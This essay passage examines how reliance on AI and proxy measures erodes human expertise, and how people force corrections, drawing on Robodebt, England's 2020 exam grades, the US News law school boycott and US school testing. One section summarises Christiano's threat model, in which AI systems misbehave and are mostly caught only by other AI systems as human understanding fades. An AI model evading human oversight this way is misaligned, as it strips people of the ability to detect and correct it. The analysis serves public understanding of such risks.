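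In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI help affects beginners. Their study, part of a research programme run by the AI company Anthropic, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using a Python code library none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

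The programmers who had used AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower, out of 27, and had not finished significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill they would most need to supervise an AI programmer. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned by making and fixing mistakes. They ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those who had AI.

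Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Seven programmers who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, while four who had it write everything averaged 39%. Two who had it write the code and then asked it how the code worked averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own methods, so the differences may only reflect stronger learners asking better questions.

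The experiment took about an hour, so it cannot show whether the AI group would have caught up after a few weeks on the job. Shen and Tamkin expect greater losses from coding agents, which need less human participation than the chat assistant they tested. They also had trouble getting a comparison group to work without AI. In their first pilot, 35% of the participants in that group used it anyway.

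Other experiments have had mixed results. In a trial with roughly 1,000 high-school students, Bastani and colleagues gave some of them unrestricted AI for mathematics practice. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), these students' practice results improved by 48%, but they did 17% worse than the control group in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints but withheld solutions largely removed the harm. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment with 354 participants, in which those randomly given AI help with fraction problems later did worse alone and gave up sooner. But results like these do not establish a lasting loss of skill, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

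Some evidence suggests that using AI can help people learn. In Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and wrote an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, although the later gain could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Contractor and Reyes also calculate an average gain from AI of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz discusses a randomised trial in which law students who used AI early in their work did better later, even without it.

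Existing expertise may help people learn from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which senior lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting tool, but junior lawyers did not. If that pattern is common, today's experts could become more skilled while fewer people qualify to replace them.

A firm that judged its junior staff only by their finished work would also tend to reward those who had learned least. A handful of the undergraduates had AI write their essays, and graders rated these 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's. A week later, the same students wrote without AI and did no better than the control group. AI had raised their essay grades, which are a proxy for learning, without improving their learning.

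Training a beginner takes longer than getting an expert back into practice. One study cited by Pedersen and colleagues found that trainees need about 325 colonoscopies to reach adequate detection in male patients and 539 in female patients. At five a week, that takes between fifteen months and two years, on top of medical school. Trainees also need a supervisor who already has the skill.

### When nobody trains anyone

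If a society that relied on AI doctors closed most of its medical schools, as Clarke expects, it would still have the textbooks. But experts also have tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* contrasts this with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and store in a document. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not write instructions that would teach somebody else to ride one.

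MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that, contrary to the common view, people could in an important sense uninvent nuclear weapons. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, their tacit knowledge would die with them, and later designers would have to reinvent much of it.

Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* includes the difficulty other countries had in copying the first bomb. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave the project top priority, but they needed four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Part of that time went into producing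 plutonium in a country devastated by war. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude nuclear device fairly quickly, which limits the argument. By analogy, a society that had lost its doctors could probably relearn how to set a broken leg long before it relearned how to diagnose a rare disease.

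Experts can also lose the chance to see the results of their work while they are still doing it. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, designers at the Livermore laboratory have based their confidence in the ageing stockpile on experiments, supercomputer codes and strong agreement among themselves. They may well be right, but they cannot confirm it with a test explosion.

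How long a profession takes to recover depends mainly on whether any practitioners are left. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each expert can train four newcomers every five years, and that the newcomers can then teach. Fifty remaining experts would become 250 after five years, then 1,250, 6,250 and 31,250, so a country that needs 10,000 would have enough after twenty years. If only five remained, it would take 25 years. If none did, people would have to learn from books and trial and error, as the Soviet designers largely did.

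Real professions would recover more slowly, because experts retire and new graduates are seldom ready to teach. But keeping even a very small group of experts greatly shortens the recovery, and a society could do this at little cost. The main difficulty may be knowing which skills to keep.

### Lost skills that nobody misses

People can usually do without a skill if they can still judge the results. A driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the car starts. But if people lose the ability to judge whether a result is good, they may not notice the loss, because they would need some idea of what a better result looked like. A lack of complaints would then be no evidence that the results were good.

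People can also relearn lost skills, and the Soviet bomb shows that determined people can do it without teachers. But its designers had an unusually clear test, since the bomb would either explode or not. Anyone relearning how to judge a good education would wait decades for results, and people would then disagree about what the results meant. Proxies are most likely to go wrong where feedback is slow or unclear, which is also where relearning is hardest.

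Perhaps AI could teach the skill, or do the judging itself. The favourable experiments are good evidence that it can teach, at least when somebody knows the right answers. It is harder to establish that AI can judge well. Contractor and Reyes used AI to grade essays, partly because human graders from the general population might not know enough about the topics. They justified this with research showing that AI ratings of writing track human ratings. Researchers can repeat that check only while there are still people whose ratings deserve trust.

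Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants. After about half an hour, nobody can keep paying attention to a screen on which almost nothing happens, so engineers add an automatic alarm. But then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. And if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, the person supervising it has no good way to tell which decisions to accept.

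In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano applied a similar idea to whole societies. He thinks the most likely route to catastrophe involves a world with "very few humans who understand the most important domains". In that world AI systems design factories, run investment firms and write most code, and when they misbehave, it is mostly other AI systems that catch them. People who cannot follow an AI's decisions have to train it on measured outcomes, so losing understanding also makes them more dependent on proxies.

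Christiano does not think such a world is bad in itself. Most people already do not understand most of what happens around them, and he says he could not explain what goes on in an Amazon warehouse, although today some human can. In his optimistic scenarios, AI systems also keep one another in check, but people wait until they have good reason to trust those systems.

Whether AI can do the checking therefore depends heavily on timing. If people test AI judges thoroughly while there are still experts to compare them with, they may be able to let some of the expertise go safely. If the experts disappear first, people can compare the AI systems only with one another, and systems trained in similar ways may share the same mistakes.

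Bainbridge suggested letting operators run an automated plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Hospitals could do some colonoscopies without AI, and schools could have some teachers mark essays unaided. This would keep people in practice and give novices a way to learn. But Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. A manager under pressure to cut costs would find that training hard to defend, since it might seem to achieve nothing for years.

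## Where the power to force a correction comes from

In late 2014, lawyers at Australia's Department of Social Services warned that a proposed way of calculating welfare debts might be unlawful. They were right, but the government adopted the method the following year and used it until November 2019. The people harmed by the method lacked the power to make anyone act on a fault that the department had the expertise to see.

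### Exit, voice and acting alone

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways to put pressure on an organisation. Exit means leaving it, as customers do when they stop going to a bad restaurant. Voice means complaining or organising to change it from within.

Customers' ability to leave (exit) can weaken the pressure from their complaints (voice). One of Hirschman's main examples was the Nigerian railway, which kept giving poor service while lorries took its business. The customers who most needed prompt delivery switched to lorries first, and they were the ones who would have complained loudest. Losing them did the managers little harm, because the railway could fall back on public money.

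Both kinds of pressure run into the collective action problem, which Clarke named as one cause of lock-in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten schools compete for pupils on a reading test, and that drilling for it leaves each school 3 units worse off. They all drill equally hard, so none gets ahead, and every head teacher would like to stop. But a school that stops alone falls to the bottom of the table and loses pupils worth 5 units, so it keeps drilling.

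If all ten schools agreed to stop drilling, each would be 3 units better off. Whether the agreement lasted would depend on the reward for breaking it. If a school could gain 5 units' worth of pupils by secretly drilling again, it would be 2 units better off for cheating, so somebody would have to enforce the agreement. If it could gain only 2, cheating would leave it 1 unit worse off, and the schools would need only enough trust to stop at the same time. Groups sometimes manage this, as when American law schools pulled out of a magazine's rankings together.

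Mancur Olson, another economist, showed in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why voice has the same weakness. A campaigner does the work but everyone shares the benefit, so most people wait for somebody else to campaign. An institution can take advantage of this by satisfying the few who complain and changing nothing for the rest.

### England's exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to arrange grades without them. The Department for Education (2025) told the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry that he also asked for the spread of grades to resemble that of earlier years.

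Schools estimated the grade each pupil would have earned and ranked their pupils in each subject. A statistical model then adjusted the estimates using the school's past results and the pupils' earlier attainment. The school's record thus became a partial proxy for each pupil's ability, so an excellent pupil at a school with weak past results could lose a grade.

Ofqual had a reason to adjust the estimates. In July it found that they were much higher than expected, and that some schools and colleges that normally had a full range of grades had submitted nothing below an A. But Jon Coles, who ran a large group of schools, told the inquiry he had warned Williamson that the model would treat hundreds of thousands of young people unfairly. Coles said Williamson told him he might be right but that it was too late to do anything. Tes reported that Williamson did not recall saying this.

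Pupils received their A-level results, which decide university places, on Thursday 13 August. Nearly 40% of grades were lower than teachers had predicted, according to EdCentral. The next day the Royal Statistical Society (2020) formally asked for a review of the models used across the UK. On Monday the government gave in, and pupils received the grades their schools had submitted.

The new grades were not obviously better. The pupils had forced out one flawed measure, but it was replaced by estimates that Ofqual had found inflated and inconsistent. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, an official review of the affair, noted that the models had not widened the gaps between social groups, although a belief that they had disadvantaged poorer pupils was a main cause of the anger. However, the regulators had done little to check individual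 results, so many pupils may still have had a fair complaint. Ofqual had four days in August 2020 to explain the models' grades to the public. It later told the inquiry that its role is to explain the unpopular result when its duties to maintain standards and to promote public confidence conflict (Ofqual, 2025).

### Australia's welfare debts

Under Australian law, a person's benefit for a fortnight depended on what they earned in that fortnight. The scheme that became known as Robodebt used a proxy for those earnings. It took the person's income for a longer period, often a whole year, from tax records and divided it evenly among the fortnights.

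Suppose a woman earns $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting that she earned nothing. Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate that she had $13,000 of unreported earnings while on benefits.

Officials had previously used such mismatches to pick out about 20,000 files a year for a person to check. By late 2016 the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, was sending out 20,000 notices a week. Recipients now had to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the source of these figures, an overview by the royal commission that later investigated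 the scheme.

By January 2017 newspapers and social media were carrying many stories about false debts. The department paused the scheme to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, examined it. In April he reported that the scheme was operating as the law required. Ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that Serena Wilson, a senior official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. This outside check made the scheme harder to correct because officials controlled what the Ombudsman learned.

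People could also appeal to a tribunal, and many of them won. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that replaced the one responsible, told parliament that the royal commission had counted 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected income averaging. His speech, in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, was partisan, but the commission's overview also describes officials correcting individual cases and otherwise ignoring the rulings. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explained that an appeal by the department would have made them public, but the department did not appeal. Each win led the department to reconsider only that person's debt, so others had to bring their own cases.

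In 2019 Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato challenged their debts in the Federal Court with help from a publicly funded legal service. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case. But its lawyers had also suggested consulting the Solicitor-General, who advised that September that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government conceded Amato's case in November and stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone. It later agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people.

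### Days in England, years in Australia

Leaving the system did little to help the victims in either country. An English pupil could sit the exam in the autumn, but might lose a university place by waiting. Australians who had stopped claiming benefits still received debt notices, and the department could take the money from their tax refunds.

The pupils were in a much better position to use voice than the people who received Robodebt notices. They came from every kind of family, including many that supported the government. They got their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers had predicted. Parents, schools and some statisticians took their side. Robodebt notices went to one household at a time over several years and didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt, so people could easily believe they owed it. Many were poor, and politicians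 had spent years portraying people on welfare as cheats, although the royal commission found very little fraud. Their allies were mostly welfare organisations, community lawyers and a few academics, whose support the government did not need.

Publicity alone does not explain the difference. Robodebt continued for almost three years after newspapers exposed it, and the targets at Wells Fargo and Stafford Hospital stayed in place for about three years after outside evidence appeared.

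The two governments also had different incentives to make a correction. Ministers in England already had the schools' grades on file, and universities were filling their places that week, so delay would have made matters worse. Ministers in Australia could have gone back to checking files by hand, but they would have given up savings they had already announced. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the victims' political weight from that of these incentives. But they suggest that people with little political weight need some other way to force a correction, which in Australia was a court.

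Votes had an effect later. The Labor Party made a royal commission an election commitment, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, and won in 2022. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important tribunal decisions on welfare, opening the rules of automated systems to independent experts, and considering a body to audit such systems. These changes would make it harder to settle complaints quietly, one at a time.

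### What a state needs from its people

Courts and elections may depend on the state's need for its people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that need. A government funded by income tax wants productive workers, so it has a reason to educate them. It also needs most people to obey the law without being forced, and it needs soldiers and police, who could refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt.

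A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how this gives people leverage. Let R be a government's revenue, s the share of it that citizens could withhold by striking or refusing to pay tax, and c the cost to the government of giving them what they want. A selfish government gives way if

sR > c

If R is 100, s is 0.6 and c is 20, refusing would cost the government 60, which is more than c, so it gives way. If AI systems come to produce most of the revenue and s falls to 0.1, refusing would cost only 10, which is less than c, and the government can ignore the demand. The citizens may be no poorer than before and no less aware of what is wrong.

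The closest existing test comes from rentier states, whose income comes largely from oil or other resources. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments become more independent of citizens when they rely less on taxing them. These governments can also use the resource income to keep the army and social elites loyal.

The statistical evidence is mixed. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But several oil-rich monarchies were undemocratic before anyone drilled there. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) tried to avoid this problem by following countries over much longer periods and comparing each with its own past. It found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on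 resources, and some of its results suggested the opposite.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had taken much of the profit until governments seized control of their oil industries around the 1970s. They again found that oil hindered democracy in the data for later years. If they are right, the effect depends on whether the government itself controls the income. Norway's government controls a great deal of oil income and Norway is still a democracy, but its democracy was well established when companies found the oil in 1969. Oil may do more to keep existing autocrats in power than to bring down democracies.

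These studies could understate the danger from AI. Oil revenue can replace taxes, but an oil state still needs guards and civil servants, and AI might replace them as well. The studies could also overstate the danger, since a ruler can seize an oilfield more easily than the income of thousands of companies that use AI, and many citizens might own shares in those companies.

### Votes, law and ownership

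People can have power over a government that does not need their work. Pensioners supply little labour, but politicians are wary of cutting pensions because pensioners vote. In the calculation above, suppose that staying in office is worth V to the government, and that refusing the demand raises its chance of losing office by p. It now gives way if

sR + pV > c

If s is 0.1, V is 50 and p is 0.3, refusing brings a loss of 10 + 15 = 25, compared with 20 for giving way. The vote therefore makes up for the lost economic leverage.

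The law can also give a single person the power to force a correction. The Australian government needed nothing from Amato, but it conceded when she took it to court. Shareholders have a similar power, since they can replace a company's directors without doing any work for it.

But formal powers can lose their practical force, as the British king's did. If p depends on citizens being able to protest, or on officials being willing to hand over power after an election, it may fall along with s. At p = 0.1 the government in the example would lose only 15 by refusing, so it would refuse. A vote, a court order or a share certificate is a claim that somebody else has to honour, and today the people who enforce such claims can refuse to help anyone ignore them. AI police would not necessarily refuse. A state could perhaps build them to refuse unlawful orders, but citizens would have to insist on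 this while they still had the leverage.

Robodebt gives some support to both sides. It shows that the law can protect people whom the government does not need, but also that officials can ignore hundreds of rulings if nobody makes them public. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state shares out the wealth from AI by paying everyone an income, it gains leverage over them. The Australian department had similar leverage because it could deduct disputed debts from people's benefits. However, people on benefits were a minority whom politicians could attack with little political risk. If nearly everyone depended on state payments, the recipients would make up nearly all of the electorate.

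### Suing the AI companies

People are already trying to use the law against AI developers. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They allege that the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems.

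The suit is mainly about catastrophic harm, but its plaintiffs also warn of a permanent loss of control. Exit does little for them, because someone who cancels a chatbot subscription is still exposed to the technology's effects on everyone else. The groups are also using their own resources on behalf of people who have not joined them, which is one way around the collective action problem. They say they have had to divert resources from other work. That claim matters legally because private plaintiffs can use the California law only if they have lost money or property.

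The suit has brought the groups publicity but has not yet restricted the companies. The day after they filed it, no court had ruled on the allegations and no company had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Even a complete victory would bind only the companies named in the suit.

Voters may have more leverage. Swenson reported that Democrats had just won back control of Congress and were stressing the need to regulate AI, which Congress had not yet done. President Trump had encouraged the companies to police themselves, though he was open to more safeguards. Some of the companies' chief executives had said they supported slowing down. If they slow down voluntarily, the public benefits but gains no power to make them continue.

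The nonprofits have a harder case than Amato had. She disputed a particular debt, and a statute specified which income the department had to count. The nonprofits are asking a court to apply a general law about business practices to an entire line of research, largely because of harms that have not happened yet.

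## Collective exit: law and medical schools and the US News rankings

In the example of ten schools that all drill for a reading test, no head teacher can safely stop alone. American law schools were in much the same situation for more than thirty years. They resented the annual ranking by the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* (US News), but they changed their admissions and budgets to do well in it. On November 16, 2022, Yale Law School announced that it would stop sending the magazine data. By the following February, 42 law schools had taken the same position, and medical schools had begun to follow.

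### What the ranking did to law schools

Law school applicants want to know which school will best prepare them for a legal career. Frye and Ryan (2025) write in *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings* that applicants had few ways to find out when US News first ranked law schools in 1987. The magazine used a single weighted score as a proxy. By 2022, 40% of the score came from surveys in which academics, lawyers and judges rated the schools, and 20% came from entering students' test scores and college grades. Only 17% came from graduates' success in finding jobs and passing the bar exam, which is required to practise. Spending per student counted for another 10%, so a school that taught equally well for less money scored lower.

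Employers and alumni, as well as applicants, used the ranking. In *Rating the Rankings* (2009), the sociologists Espeland and Sauder described champagne and bonuses at schools that rose, and emergency meetings and fears of dismissal at schools that fell. Their earlier article *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) used interviews with law school staff to show how schools adapted. Schools moved scholarship money toward applicants with high test scores and sent brochures to the people who filled in the reputation survey. Some admitted weaker applicants as part-time students, whose scores US News did not then count. Others gave unemployed graduates temporary jobs, or encouraged professors to take leave in the spring because US News counted teachers in the autumn.

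### From one school to sixty-two

Gary Roberts, a former law dean in Indiana, had once tried to leave the US News rankings on his own. He recalled that "absolutely nothing" happened as a result, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Rankings revolt*. In 2021, after repeated problems with that year's ranking, the law professor Derek MullerIasked whether law schools could coordinate well enough to end it, in *USNWR law school ranking fiasco ends with a whimper* on his blog, Excess of Democracy. He expected any attempt to end in infighting.

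Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, set out the school's reasons in *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report Rankings* (Gerken, 2022). Yale paid for many of its graduates to work in public interest jobs, but US News discounted these jobs so heavily that it effectively counted the graduates as unemployed. Its measure of student debt left out loan forgiveness programmes, and a school could improve its debt figure by admitting students rich enough not to borrow. The weight given to test scores and grades pushed schools to spend scholarship money on high scorers rather than on poorer students who needed it more. Gerken wrote that only Yale and Harvard still based aid entirely on need.

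Harvard Law School left the same day. It gave similar reasons and said that it and other schools had raised them with US News for several years. Berkeley followed the next day, and Stanford and Georgetown the day after that. By December 10, sixteen schools had left, including thirteen of the top fifteen, according to TaxProf Blog's *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard*. Chicago, then ranked third, stayed.

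Harvard Medical School withdrew on January 17, 2023. Its dean, George Daley, objected more to ranking medical schools at all than to any particular formula. A week later, the medical schools of Stanford, the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) and Mount Sinai announced that they were leaving too. Stanford Medicine's *Stanford School of Medicine withdraws from U.S. News & World Report rankings* (2023) blamed the methodology, while Mount Sinai's *U.S. News Medical School Rankings* (2023) argued that no set of numbers could capture the quality of medical education. Penn's medical school mentioned the law schools' decisions when it explained its own.

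According to Tipping the Scales' *U.S. News Takes Aim at Top Law Schools Amidst Rankings Boycott*, US News executive chairman Eric Gertler suggested that top law schools were boycotting the rankings so they would be free to admit students with lower scores if the Supreme Court ruled against affirmative action. The Court was about to decide the issue, which may have affected the timing of the boycott, but Harvard's complaints were older than that.

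TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (2025) counts 62 law schools that sent no data for the 2023 edition. That is 20 more than had publicly announced they would withhold it, and some of the schools that made no announcement may not have been protesting.

### Why the top schools could go first

Yale had come first every year since the ranking began, so applicants hardly needed the ranking to learn about it. Staying in also hurt Yale more than most schools, because its fellowships and aid policy lowered its score. US News could not easily retaliate against the most prestigious schools. In remarks reprinted by TaxProf Blog, Russell Korobkin, then interim dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out that few people would believe a ranking in which the leading schools had all dropped to around 50th place.

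In *As other top law schools boycott US News rankings, NYU stays put* (Washington Square News, 2022), David Bloomfield, an expert in education law, said that many lower-ranked schools had too much to lose by leaving. He also described a snowball effect, in which Yale's decision gave other schools cover to leave.

Sociologists call this a threshold process, after work that Mark Granovetter published in 1978. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten schools would gain 3 units by leaving a ranking, because it could then spend its money as it thinks best. If it left alone, the first school would lose 3 units in applicants, the second 4, the third 5, and so on up to 12 for the tenth. Each departure reduces the loss for every remaining school by 1, since a ranking that good schools reject looks less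 authoritative. A school leaves once its loss is no greater than its gain of 3.

The first school leaves at once. This reduces what the second school would lose by leaving from 4 to 3, so it leaves too. The third school's loss then falls from 5 to 3, and eventually all ten leave. If the second school's dean refuses to leave under any circumstances, the first school still leaves, but the third school's loss falls only to 4, so it and the others stay. One school leaves instead of ten, although only the second school's preferences have changed.

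Decades of unsuccessful complaints are therefore weak evidence that people cannot abandon a measure. One participant leaving first may be enough for the others to follow. But nobody can count on that happening, because a small change in one school's position can prevent it.

Unlike the exit in the example, the law schools' exit continued after one school, Chicago, refused to join. Perhaps some departures had more influence than others. In the example, if the first school's exit reduces every other school's loss from leaving by 2 instead of 1, the third school leaves even though the second stays, and the remaining seven follow. It is also hard to tell how much the law schools influenced one another. Harvard's dean wrote that the school had deliberated for several months, so it might have left that autumn even if Yale had stayed.

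US News then made leaving safer. On January 2, 2023, it wrote to the deans that it would rank every law school, including those that sent it nothing, using data that the American Bar Association (ABA), which accredits them, already required them to publish. The number of announced departures rose from 23 in early January to 42 by February 10. The survey deadline in late January probably explains part of the rise, but many of these schools left when doing so carried less risk for them and had less effect on the ranking.

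### The new formula

The same letter, which Spivey Consulting's *Official U.S. News Statement on Law School Rankings Methodology Changes* (2023) reproduces, promised a different formula. US News had talked to more than 100 deans and representatives of law schools in the weeks since Yale's announcement. It dropped spending per student and student debt, and it gave full credit for long-term, full-time fellowships that schools paid for themselves. Lat, in *The New U.S. News Rankings*, listed most of the old and new weights:

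| Part of the score | Before the exit | From 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment and bar exam results | 17% | 58% |
| Reputation surveys | 40% | 25% |
| Entering students' test scores and grades | 20% | 9% |
| Spending per student | 10% | none |
| Everything else | 13% | 8% |

The new weights were still in force for the 2026–27 edition, according to TaxProf Blog's *Projected 2027-28 U.S. News Law School Rankings* (2026).

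This was a real correction, and it came less than seven weeks after Yale left, but it reflected what the most powerful schools wanted. US News immediately fixed its treatment of fellowships, which few schools can afford to offer in large numbers. It put off the questions of need-based aid and loan forgiveness, which affect poorer students everywhere, saying they needed more time. Gerken said seeing how US News made its decisions had only "cemented" Yale's choice to leave.

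The new formula has its own loopholes. Suppose that 180 of a school's 200 graduates find suitable jobs, which gives it an employment rate of 90%. If the school pays for long-term fellowships for ten of the remaining graduates, it raises that rate, which is worth a third of the total score, to 95%. The fellows may do valuable work, but the rate would be the same if they didn't. US News did make this expensive by excluding short-term jobs.

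The changes also moved schools up or down the rankings for reasons that had little to do with their teaching. In one year the University of Oklahoma rose 37 places and the University of Hawaii fell 44. Some law schools may miss the old spending measure. According to TaxProf Blog, Muller pointed out that it had given deans an argument for more money from their universities.

Schools have less reason to use scholarships to attract high scorers now that test scores count for less in the rankings. They may still do so, and schools that still compete for the same applicants may find it hard to move the money back to students in need.

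### Withdrawing data and escaping influence

A school that withdraws its data stops helping US News produce the rankings. But the rankings still influence the school until applicants, employers and alumni, who never supplied the data, stop acting on them.

Law schools changed little by withdrawing their data. US News could get about 80% of the formula's inputs without their cooperation, according to Leiter Reports' *A boycott of USNews.com will only succeed if most law schools* (2022). Penn's law school left in 2022, but in April 2026 The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026) was still reporting the school's overall score and its reputation among lawyers. Some schools still sent promotional material to Muller, who had a vote in the reputation survey, after announcing their departure, according to Above the Law's *Law School Rankings 'Boycott' Seems Like… Not So Much A Boycott* (2022).

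The schools that left also gave up some influence, because US News discarded their ratings of other schools. Muller calculated in Excess of Democracy's *Did "boycotting" the USNWR law rankings affect those schools' peer scores?* that their own ratings from academics fell by an average of 0.043 points on a five-point scale, compared with less than 0.01 for schools that took part. The average drop was small, though Yale lost 0.2 points.

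Many schools resumed sending data. The number that sent none fell from 62 in the 2023 edition to just over 50 in 2024 and just over 40 in 2025. ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings* reports that 157 of 198 schools answered the survey in 2026, so about as many stayed out as the year before. The threshold example can also run backward. If the benefit of staying out drops from 3 units to 2, perhaps because US News can manage without the data, the tenth school returns. That makes staying out more damaging for the ninth school, which returns too, and eventually all ten are back. The real exit reversed only in part. Thirteen of the fourteen top schools in the 2023 edition had sent no data, and all thirteen still sent none in 2025, so staying out probably does them very little harm.

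Medical schools had more effect than law schools because US News depended more on the data they sent. In 2023 it still ranked medical schools that sent none. A year later, a fifth of the previous year's top 100 medical schools did not return the survey, and US News replaced its numbered ranks with four broad tiers. It listed Harvard, Johns Hopkins and Penn as unranked. It also dropped reputation surveys, which ended its lists of the best schools for surgery and other specialities, according to TaxProf Blog's *U.S. News Replaces Ordinal Ranking Of Medical Schools With Tiers* (2024). More law schools withheld data that year, at 27%, but US News kept their numbered ranks because their accreditor publishes so much about them.

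By 2026, only 102 of 203 medical schools qualified for the research tiers (Advisory Board, *The best medical schools for 2026, according to US News*, 2026), though some of the rest had merely sent too little data. The tiers still carry prestige. Ohio State's medical school advertised that it was one of only 16 in the top tier (Trinoskey and Shaffer, *College of Medicine rated in Tier 1 for 2026-2027 Best Medical Schools*). A top-tier place is easier to get than it used to be because several of the most famous schools are absent.

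### Whether applicants still care

Frye and Ryan argue that law school applicants had largely stopped paying attention to the US News ranking before any school withdrew from it. They compared each school's yearly change in rank with the next year's change in its entering students' test scores and grades, relative to other schools. If applicants follow the ranking, a school that rises should attract a stronger class. The eight correlations, covering changes in rank from 2014 to 2022, ranged from −0.15 to 0.09, and half were negative.

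That is weaker evidence of indifference than it seems, because an applicant may ignore a move from 40th to 43rd and still care a great deal about the difference between 5th and 50th. Frye and Ryan's earlier work found that the schools students chose matched the US News order fairly well. Rothstein and Yoon (2024), in *Rankings without U.S. News*, studied applicants from 1988 to 2017 and found a strong preference for a handful of top schools, but little sign that students distinguished between neighbours further down. Regression to the mean also lowers the correlation, even if applicants care about rank, because a school that happens to enrol an unusually strong class tends to climb in the ranking and its next class will probably be more ordinary.

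The study also cannot measure the effect of the boycott, because every change in rank it used came before Yale left. If Frye and Ryan are right, the boycott contributed little to the ranking's decline, and the decline may help explain why schools could by then leave without serious harm to themselves.

Admissions officers have since become more doubtful about the ranking, but they still worry about it. *Most Law School Admissions Officers Continue to Question the Rankings' Prestige* (2026) reports on a mid-2025 survey of 82 law schools by Kaplan, a test-preparation company. It found that 58% of admissions officers thought the ranking had lost some prestige in the last couple of years, up from 51% in Kaplan's 2023 survey. Only 9% said they were considering leaving the ranking. One explained that leaving would endanger the school's highly ranked speciality programme. Others joked that they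 stay up past midnight to see the new list.

Employers may now rely on prestige more than before. Large law firms have started making offers before students receive their first grades, so the firms have little to judge students by except which school admitted them. TaxProf Blog's *Law School Boycotts Made the U.S. News Rankings a Joke* (2025) quotes a critic who thinks the boycott therefore hurt students, because it spoiled a useful guide to prestige just when they needed one. That is an odd defence of a ranking meant to reflect the quality of education, but no school can escape employers' reliance on prestige by withholding data. As long as firms hire by the name of the school, law schools will compete for applicants with high test scores whether or not US News counts those scores.

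## Reversal by legislation: school testing in the United States

Law schools sent data to US News voluntarily and could stop, but public schools could not opt out of the No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002. A state could avoid the law only by giving up federal money for poor pupils, so anyone who wanted to end it had to persuade Congress. Congress replaced it in December 2015, almost fourteen years later, but kept much of it.

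### A target that rose to 100%

The goal was for every child to learn to read and do maths well, including the poor and minority children whom many schools had neglected. The proxy was the share of pupils who scored "proficient" on their state's own test. Under the rules summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *K-12 Education*, states had to test pupils in reading and maths every year in grades 3 to 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14) and at least once in high school.

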